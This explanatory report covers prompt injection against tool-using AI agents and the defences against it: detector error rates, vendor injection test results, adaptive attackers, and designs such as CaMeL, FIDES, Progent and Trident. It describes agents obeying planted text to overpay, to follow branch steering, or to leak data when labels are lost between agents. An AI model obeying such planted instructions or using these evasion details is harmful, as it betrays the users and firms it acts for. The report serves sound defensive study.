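The final recheck mattered most when permission changed after the plan had passed. In 112 scripted cases, permission expired, the user withdrew it, or it otherwise stopped applying. The version of ARGUS that relied on the earlier authorization rejected none of the outdated actions, while the version that checked the live authorization rejected all of them. The tests ran locally with simulated payments. Like commit-time authorization, ARGUS protects only actions that pass through it, and it depends on the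 conditions staying the same between its last check and the write.

### An authorised action can still have a planted reason

An atomic check can establish that an action is permitted when it happens, but not why the agent chose it. Suppose the supplier sells a standard licence for $540 and an extended one for $590, and the manager's approval covers either. An outsider plants a sentence in an e-mail that persuades the assistant to buy the extended one. The purchase still passes every check, because the approval is in force, the price is under $600, the money goes to the right account, and nobody has cancelled the run.

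A narrower approval would prevent this purchase, but most tasks leave the agent some choices. Santos-Grueiro lists the agent's intent among the things the Lean proof doesn't cover. Uchibeke (2026) likewise says that the system in *Before the Tool Call*, which authorises individual tool calls, evaluates "actions, not content". *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that defending against attacks on the details of an already authorised action requires both the authorisation check and a record of where the agent's information came from.

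Planted text can also get the permission granted. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studies web pages whose text leads a browser agent to grant access that its task never mentioned. If a system accepts the agent's click as the user's consent, the resulting grant is real, current and exact, so a check at the commit point will accept it. Either the grant has to come from someone an attacker can't instruct through planted text, or the service that receives it has to compare it with the user's original request.

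## How much repeated content checks can catch

A check on the payment will not catch the sentence in the e-mail that steers the purchasing assistant towards the $590 licence. To catch it, a system has to inspect the e-mail and everything else the assistant reads, which could contain similar instructions. Vendors' hooks and gateways make this possible, but detectors of hostile text make mistakes, and they have many chances to do so in each agent run.

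### How errors add up over a run

Take again a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, with independent errors. (All the rates in this part are invented.) The chance that it interrupts a clean run of n items is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The chance that a false alarm stops a clean run at least once is 11.4% for the assistant's twelve items and 95% for an agent that reads 300. To interrupt only 1% of clean twelve-item runs, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.08% of harmless items.

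Now suppose the detector misses 5% of hostile items, and an attacker gets three of them in front of the assistant. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

That is far better than having no check, which would let all three items through. The remaining harm depends on what the system does after an alarm. If it removes the flagged item and lets the agent continue, as AWS's sample hooks do, one missed item may be enough for the attack to succeed. If it halts the run until a person has reviewed it, and the payment comes last, the attack succeeds only if the detector misses all three items, which happens 0.0125% of the time. The attacker would then do better to send a single e-mail, which passes 5% of the time. Halting is safer, but it makes each false alarm more disruptive.

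When attacks are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 items are hostile. If the detector flags 95 of them along with 999 harmless items, only about 9% of its alarms are real. Reviewers will soon expect each new alarm to be false, much as people stop reading approval prompts.

### Why the errors are not independent

In practice, errors cluster. The firm's purchasing rules consist of instructions, and one supplier's e-mails may all use the same pushy sales language. If the detector misreads one such e-mail, it will probably misread the next. If the error rate stays at 1%, clustering puts the false alarms in fewer runs, so the share of runs with a false alarm falls below 11.4%. It would be 1% if the detector always misjudged either all twelve items or none. But the same users would keep getting the alarms, and a firm whose purchasing rules set off the detector could get one on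 every purchase.

Clustering also lowers the 14.3% towards 5% if the three hostile items resemble one another. But both figures assume a 5% miss rate, which rises if an attacker can find out which wordings the detector tends to miss and uses those. If the detector misses the chosen wording 60% of the time, three identical copies get through 60% of the time. If its misses on the three items are independent, at least one gets through 94% of the time. So the simple formula probably overstates how many clean runs a detector interrupts, and it can badly understate how often a determined attacker gets past.

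Several detectors in a row catch fewer hostile items when they tend to miss the same ones. Two detectors that each miss 5% of hostile items would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but 5% if both missed the same items.

Attacks on models themselves show the same clustering. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a test by the security company Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would have been 38% and 99%. Presumably some of the test situations were easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so further attempts on the hard ones added little.

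### What the system cards report

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report it published with the model, includes tests of what the company calls probes. These inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like a planted instruction.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | Success without probes | Success with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
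| Gray Swan's benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, older attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
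| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None (with a check on actions as well) |

The benchmark in the top row uses 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked on many models. The coding and computer-use tests use an automated attack tool that Gray Swan optimised on the test scenarios themselves.

Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. The share of attempts matters more to a firm that receives an occasional hostile e-mail. The probes alone changed little for a firm that someone has singled out and can attack hundreds of times, because the number of scenarios matters more in that case.

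The benefit also varied by model. On the same test, probes cut the attempt rate from 90.93% to 18.21% for Claude Opus 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. A firm can't assume that a detector that works well with one model will help as much with another.

Adding a safeguard can evidently make an agent easier to attack. Much of Fable 5.1's weakness to attacks in coding comes from another safeguard, a separate classifier meant to stop people from misusing the model for cyberattacks. In the stronger test, this classifier sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came through that model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

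The browser result is the most encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the probes contributed, because Claude's "auto mode" combines them with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The attacks also came from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody tuned them to get past auto mode. None of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3% if the attempts were independent. If attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the 110 scenarios are the better unit, and the limit is nearer 3%.

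Opus 4.8 depended more on safeguards against browser hijacking than the later Opus 5 did. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards cut the hijacking rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that they cut the rate for Opus 5 from 3.7% to zero across 129 scenarios.

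A model's score depends heavily on the test. The Decoder gives Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts, but the September card lists 4.8% for the same model. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to what it reports. It also began counting answers from fallback models, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

Anthropic gives no false positive rate with these results, which is a serious omission because a probe that flagged every tool result would stop every attack but make the agent useless. Microsoft's guide to Prompt Shields advises developers on handling false positives, but it also gives no rate for them and doesn't state how many attacks the shields catch.

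OpenAI reports a robustness score, where higher is better. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the model scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The remaining 2.87% can't be compared with Anthropic's rates unless the tests and the number of attempts match. If 2.87% were the chance of success on each of ten independent attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once 25% of the time. Scores also depend on which attacks are tested, and VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services.

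The September card's one result for Google is for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was the most robust model from any other company on Gray Swan's benchmark. Its attack success rate was 9.2% after 15 attempts, while most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic left out models that earlier competitions had targeted, because attackers had often tailored their attacks to them. That makes the comparison fairer, although the other companies' models may have had extra safeguards running. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, includes a successful attack on Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor knows of no other benchmark with a successful attack on that model.

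### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past published defences that looked strong against fixed sets of known attacks. Anthropic cites the study in warning that fixed tests can give a false sense of security. For example, in Anthropic's own coding results, the success rate without probes rose from 9.26% with the older attacker to 56.87% with the stronger one, against the same model in the same 40 scenarios, because the stronger attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

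Defenders reply that such tests are harsher than real life. The attacker in the coding tests had optimised its attacks on the same scenarios used in the tests and had 200 attempts at each. As Anthropic points out, a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. On this view, a detector that makes attacks take more effort is useful even if it can't stop them all.

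A rough calculation supports this argument. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. Against the stronger attacker, the probes raise this average from 1.8 to 7.8. Each of the six extra failures gives the defender another chance to notice and block the sender, provided someone reads the alarms.

The argument is weaker when the attempts fall on different victims. Anthropic itself gives the example of one e-mail sent to a thousand inboxes. The extra copies cost the attacker almost nothing. If the e-mail works with probability p on each agent that reads it, the expected number of compromised agents is 1,000 × p, however much the successes cluster. Even if p is only 0.1%, one agent is compromised on average, and each firm sees only a single attempt.

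An attacker who keeps trying can also get past the safeguards. VentureBeat reports that in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, the chance of at least one successful attack by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Defenders therefore argue for combining detectors with other layers of defense. Auto mode does this by checking what the agent does as well as what it reads.

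### Checking the text and checking the action

A check on entry inspects an item before the model uses it, so it can find a planted instruction early but can't determine whether the agent would have obeyed it. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) counted how often a Qwen model obeyed planted instructions in AgentDojo's simulated tasks. Of 789 runs with planted instructions, 189 led to an unsafe tool call. In the banking and chat suites, none of the 249 attacked runs did. A perfect content detector that halted the agent would have stopped all 789 runs, including the 600 in which the model made no unsafe call. That may be the right policy, since the next planted text could work, but it's a serious drawback if the halted tasks were urgent.

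A check on actions ignores text that the agent ignores. Its difficulty is that harmful and legitimate actions often look alike, as Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found when they replayed AgentDojo's recorded runs through a monitoring program. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval before a risky kind of action:

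- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing settings or operating a device

In the recorded runs of GPT-4o, at least one rule fired in 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and in 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Because there were so few harmless runs, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere between 22% and 38%.

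These figures are weak evidence of how well approval rules would work in a real system. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the rules fired on every action in a risky category. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple keyword list would have done the same. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because paying a legitimate bill also moves money. In the travel tasks, which seldom involve moving money or sending data, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

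In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, a rule fired at that call, which is still early enough if the system holds the call back. But the rules respond only to the kind of action, so harmless steps may have set off some of the earlier alarms.

The age of the recordings is another limitation, since they show GPT-4o, which gave in to 28.9% of the attacks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) had the opposite problem, because the frontier agents in AgentDojo's published logs mostly refuse, leaving too few successful attacks to test a monitor on. It cuts each recording soon after the planted text arrives and generates new endings, so that every task has both obedient and harmless versions. This makes coverage more even, but the results describe constructed behaviour and can't be used to estimate how often an agent would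 obey.

The purchasing assistant example shows what each check can detect. The table assumes that the action check has access to the manager's limits and the firm's own records.

| Event | Check on entry | Check on the action |
|---|---|---|
| An e-mail orders payment to another account | Can detect the order | Can detect the wrong account |
| An e-mail steers the assistant to the $590 licence | Can detect the steering | Nothing to detect, as the approval covers this licence |
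| A web page tells the assistant to call a rival seller unreliable | Can detect the instruction | Nothing to detect, as the assistant only writes an answer |
| A stored note contains a false account number | No instruction to detect | Can detect the wrong account |
| The assistant orders too many seats by mistake | No hostile text to detect | Can detect the wrong quantity |

An action check is more precise when it also tracks where the action's details came from, such as whether a payee's name appeared in an earlier lookup. But the record of earlier lookups can contain text from an attacker. Kekatos and colleagues found that a single planted line defeated a naive check of this kind in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. When they tied each detail to the specific lookup that produced it, the planted line no longer worked, and the check caught as many attacks as before without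 flagging more harmless runs.

Anthropic argues that an attack on auto mode has to defeat both layers "independently". If the entry check misses 5% of attacks and the action check misses 10%, then 0.5% would get through if the errors were independent, and 5% would if every attack that got past the entry check also got past the action check. The two layers check different things, so their errors probably overlap less than those of two text detectors. Both can still miss a polite notice of new bank details from a supplier the firm has never paid before, because the notice reads like ordinary business, the payment is within the limit, and the firm has no earlier account number to compare it with.

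## Designs that do not depend on recognising hostile text

A polite e-mail with new bank details may get past a detector, but its wording matters much less if nothing in an e-mail can change where the money goes. The best fix for the Unix file race, acting through the file's handle instead of its name, works on the same principle. An agent can apply it by basing decisions on the user's request, which an outsider can't edit, and limiting how later text can affect those decisions.

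### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2025, applies this principle by splitting the agent between two language models. The first plans and never reads outside text, which goes to a second model that can't act. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The plan sets out which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
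2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. The planning model doesn't see the text they return.
3. When the plan needs something from outside text, such as a name in an e-mail, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns only the requested data.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a provenance label, which records where the value came from and who may read it.
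5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short piece of code that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their labels.

Splitting the work between the models stops an outsider from adding steps to the plan, but doesn't by itself protect the values the plan uses. If the plan sends a document to an address the quarantined model found in an e-mail, text planted in that e-mail could change the address without changing the plan. The labels and policies are meant to catch this.

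### The $600 licence under CaMeL

For the request to renew the drawing software if the price is at most $600, the plan might be:

1. Look up the product and the number of seats in the firm's licence database.
2. Fetch the supplier's page for that product.
3. Ask the quarantined model for the renewal price, as a number.
4. If the price is at most $600, pay it to the account in the firm's supplier records. Otherwise, tell the manager.

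An e-mail from someone posing as the supplier has no effect on this plan because the plan never uses it. If a different plan did take the account number from the e-mail, the label would record that, and a policy that accepts only accounts from the firm's records would block the payment. Neither protection depends on recognising the e-mail as fraudulent. However, a new supplier has no account on record, so a person would have to approve or set up the first payment.

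A hostile supplier page can still control the price the assistant receives. If the page lists $599 for a licence that costs $540, the firm may overpay by $59. If it lists $640, the assistant won't buy the licence, which may then expire. The sentence that steered the assistant towards the $590 licence would no longer change which product it orders, because the product comes from the firm's database. That sentence would still work if the plan let the quarantined model choose the product from the page.

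The page can therefore determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this problem, known as branch steering, in agents that operate a computer. It does little harm when the choice is whether to buy a licence, but it could do a lot if one branch deletes files. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes giving each branch a list of permitted destinations and tools during planning, then checking outgoing requests against the list for the branch taken. This limits what each branch can do, but outside text can still influence which branch the agent takes.

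The payment also needs a suitable policy. One example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. That rule would block this purchase, since the price comes from the supplier's website. The firm would need a rule that requires a trusted account but accepts any amount up to $600. Writing such rules takes work, and *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of one of its tests because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each set of tasks.

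### FIDES and information-flow control

FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent plan as it goes. It attaches two labels to each piece of data. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other records who may read the data. In information-flow control, labels follow data as it moves and combines. Anything derived from both a trusted and an untrusted item counts as untrusted, and only people who may read both items may read the result.

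The agent's context has labels too. If the model reads an untrusted e-mail, its later decisions count as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted tool results in variables, which the model can pass to another tool without reading. The model can also query an isolated second model about a variable and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. Such an answer can hardly carry an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it.

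The label for permitted readers guards against leaks. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives the example of a stranger who posts in a public code project, asking for information from a private project to be included in a public comment. A confidentiality policy can block that comment because the public is not among the permitted readers, even if the request seems harmless.

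In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on. The automatic scorer had counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues rejected them on review. When there was no attack, however, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 52.5%, and the share of office tasks from 75% to 59%. Many of the lost banking tasks involved reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. In other cases the model made mistakes, such as confusing variable names. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with the reasoning model o1, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

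In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES as part of the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers.

### Prompt Flow Integrity and Progent

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides the work between a trusted agent with full access and an untrusted agent with little or none. The trusted agent receives a placeholder (a "data ID") in place of each piece of outside text. It can pass the placeholder to a tool or ask the untrusted agent to extract something from the text. The system alerts the user if untrusted data is about to enter a privileged action or the final answer. It also asks for approval before the trusted agent follows instructions found in outside text.

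On a modified version of AgentDojo, Prompt Flow Integrity completed 61.9% of tasks and no attack succeeded. An ordinary agent completed 81.4%, but only 12.4% without an attack succeeding. However, Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever the system alerted the user, and a real user might have ignored the alert and continued. The system raised 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asks before every tool call. Kim and colleagues also examined 108 tasks that only the ordinary agent completed. They traced about three quarters of the failures to the trusted agent mishandling placeholders or asking poor questions about the hidden text.

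*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes a less restrictive approach. Its agent still reads outside text, but each tool call has to match a rule about the tool and its arguments. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as tool results arrive. A logic solver then checks whether a change would allow any call that the old rules did not. If it would, someone has to approve the change; otherwise it takes effect automatically.

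For the purchasing assistant, the rules might at first allow only searching and reading. Once the assistant has looked up the supplier's account, the model might propose a rule that allows one payment to that account. The solver would class this as an expansion, so the manager would have to approve it. A planted e-mail could also lead the model to propose such a rule with a different account number.

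On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on completed tasks, even though the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the rules. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete rules, and that hostile tool results may loosen those rules. The approval step prevents this loosening only if the approver notices what the new rule would allow.

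### Security and completed tasks

*Trident* (2026) compares three of these designs on the same models and introduces a fourth, also called Trident. The tests use AgentDojo and a new test suite, ReplanInject. In 43 of ReplanInject's 45 tasks, part of the plan depends on text the agent reads. Each cell in the table gives the result for GPT-4.1, then for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a design asked for approval, the researchers always granted it.

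| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5%, 86.6% | 34.1%, 0% | 20.2%, 58.9% |
| CaMeL | 42.3%, 46.4% | 0%, 0% | 9.8%, 8.8% |
| FIDES | 25.8%, 38.1% | 0.1%, 0% | 5.1%, 3.3% |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5%, 84.5% | 3.1%, 0% | 36.6%, 75.2% |
| Progent | 76.3%, 83.5% | 4.6%, 0% | 35.4%, 55.7% |
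| Trident | 68.0%, 79.4% | 0.1%, 0% | 54.2%, 64.4% |

CaMeL roughly halved the number of AgentDojo tasks completed. It did not measurably improve security for Sonnet 4.5, because the model already resisted every attack in the suite. The case for such a restrictive design therefore depends on attacks that the model does not already resist.

In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model resisted all the selected older attacks, but newly generated ones succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence. With CaMeL, 2.5% of the new attacks succeeded, but the model completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, 7.5% succeeded and the model completed 90% of its tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have let through one attack and PromptArmor three.

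On those figures, most firms would choose the filter. But an attacker can keep rewording a planted instruction until a filter misses it, whereas no wording can add a step to a plan that CaMeL has already written. CaMeL therefore makes more sense for an agent that moves large sums than for one that sorts newsletters.

### The objection from open-ended tasks

Suppose the manager writes, "Deal with the supplier's e-mail about the renewal." The e-mail might ask for a payment, a signed form or a new seat count. CaMeL writes its plan before anything reads the e-mail, so the plan can include the right steps only if it allows for every likely request.

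Li and colleagues built the AgentDyn test suite around tasks like this. All 60 require the agent to adjust its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction in outside text, such as a request to log in first. Agents without a defence completed 10% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the model. Agents using CaMeL completed none with any of the four models, and those using Progent completed 3% to 25%. According to Li and colleagues, Progent has trouble assigning the right permissions when there are many tools, and its errors build up until it blocks nearly every useful one. They instructed the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the results don't show how well the designs work when users can step in.

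CaMeL does badly on such tasks for other reasons besides its fixed plan. With GPT-4.1, it completed 116 of its 1,215 runs on ReplanInject. In 574 runs, the policy blocked a call because the call depended on untrusted data, even though it contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the plan needed. CaMeL's developers had written the policies for AgentDojo, so policies written for these tasks might let it complete more runs.

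One reply to the objection is that many tasks only appear to be open-ended. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* finds that a capable model can often anticipate what will appear on screen and write a plan with branches for each possibility. The system can also generate several plans in parallel and merge them. According to the paper, this should work better as models improve, but dependence on outside data remains the main limit. Adding branches also gives an attacker more paths to choose from.

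Another approach is to involve the user. FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of attacked ReplanInject runs with Sonnet 4.5, more than any other design in the comparison. But its planner read untrusted text in 90% of those runs, after which the user's review was the only check. When the researchers approved everything, 6.0% of the attacks succeeded. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) aims to reduce the number of questions put to the user by telling the planner about the labels and policies, so that it can avoid steps that would be blocked. The user can also endorse data as trustworthy instead of approving each action that depends on it.

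Trident allows outside text to affect the plan, but only through a narrow channel. Its planner can ask a quarantined model questions with a fixed set of answers, such as which of three known suppliers sent an e-mail. Each answer uses up part of a budget, measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer costs 1 bit, and a choice among three suppliers costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58. If β is the budget for answers and σ the budget for signals such as whether a call succeeded, an attacker can choose among at most

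2^(β + σ)

visible sequences of steps, with the user's input and the random choices of the models held fixed. The researchers proved this limit in Lean for a model of the system.

The limit is loose in practice. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total would permit about 16.8 million sequences. The budgets were too high to affect these runs, so the measured protection came from hiding the text, from the policies and from the user.

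The policies require the recipient of a payment to come from a trusted record. In the main example of *Trident*, an agent handles a caterer's e-mail containing an invoice. Before anything reads the e-mail, the system selects a rule that allows one payment, up to a maximum, to an account in the company's vendor records. The e-mail can affect which known vendor gets paid and how much, within the maximum, but it can't supply a new account number.

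Across four models, Trident completed 54% to 74% of attacked ReplanInject runs. No tested attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, and 3.4% to 4.8% succeeded if the user approved everything. Each run cost $0.10 to $0.24, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent. When the choice of actions depended on outside text, Trident completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs. Of the 48 failed runs the researchers read, only one failed because it needed text that Trident had hidden, and most of the others failed because a model made a mistake. This supports the view that better models will reduce these failures.

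Some requests are too vague for any of these designs to handle reliably. If the user says only "Do what Jane's email says," no policy can always distinguish what the user wants from what an attacker has added. Between 14% and 28% of attacks on tasks like this succeeded against Trident when the user approved everything. Naming the supplier, the account or a spending limit in the request helps because it gives the policy something to enforce.

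### Stale facts, wrong policies and mislabelled sources

These designs limit how far late content can redirect the agent, but they don't keep facts up to date. If the supplier raises the price after CaMeL reads it, the label on the old price is still correct, and the old price still passes the policy. Running the plan as a program may shorten the interval between reading the price and paying, since the planning model doesn't have to run again before the payment. But the quarantined model still takes time to read the page, and the gap would remain unless the supplier's system checked the price and took the payment in one atomic step.

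A policy can also allow too much. When users rejected the attacker's requests, only one AgentDojo attack succeeded against Trident. It asked the agent to visit a web page, which the policy for chat tasks allowed without approval. Policies that judge each call separately can also miss harm that builds up over several payments, but Trident's policies can count earlier calls and compare their values.

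Nikolaou and colleagues also check rules that span several steps, but they do it before CaMeL runs the plan. Their system converts the plan into a simplified model of its possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. It shows any such path to the planning model, which can then correct the plan. The check can catch a missing approval step only if someone has written a rule requiring approval.

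Policies that check tool calls don't stop attacks that need no tool call. Shi and colleagues note that Progent does not address attacks that change only the text an agent writes, such as a web page that biases the agent against a rival seller.

These designs also depend on correct labels. For their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the suite targeted it. This gave FIDES nearly ideal labels, but a firm has no list of the attacks it will face.

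Labels can also disappear when agents pass work to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The coordinator correctly treated the applications as untrusted, but it put a summary of them into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction planted in the database then made the messaging agent send the applicants' information to an outsider. The architecture firm's buying and reporting agents would face the same risk.

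The proposed fix sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the data keeps its labels. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate to zero, compared with 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 12.9% without CaMeL. The agents also completed fewer tasks with the fix, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

A channel between agents cannot correct a label that was wrong from the start. If a colleague at the architecture firm copies the impostor's account number into the supplier records, CaMeL will treat the number as trusted and pay that account. Trident treats anything an agent wrote during an earlier task as untrusted, so it would catch the error if the assistant had copied the number, but not if a person had.
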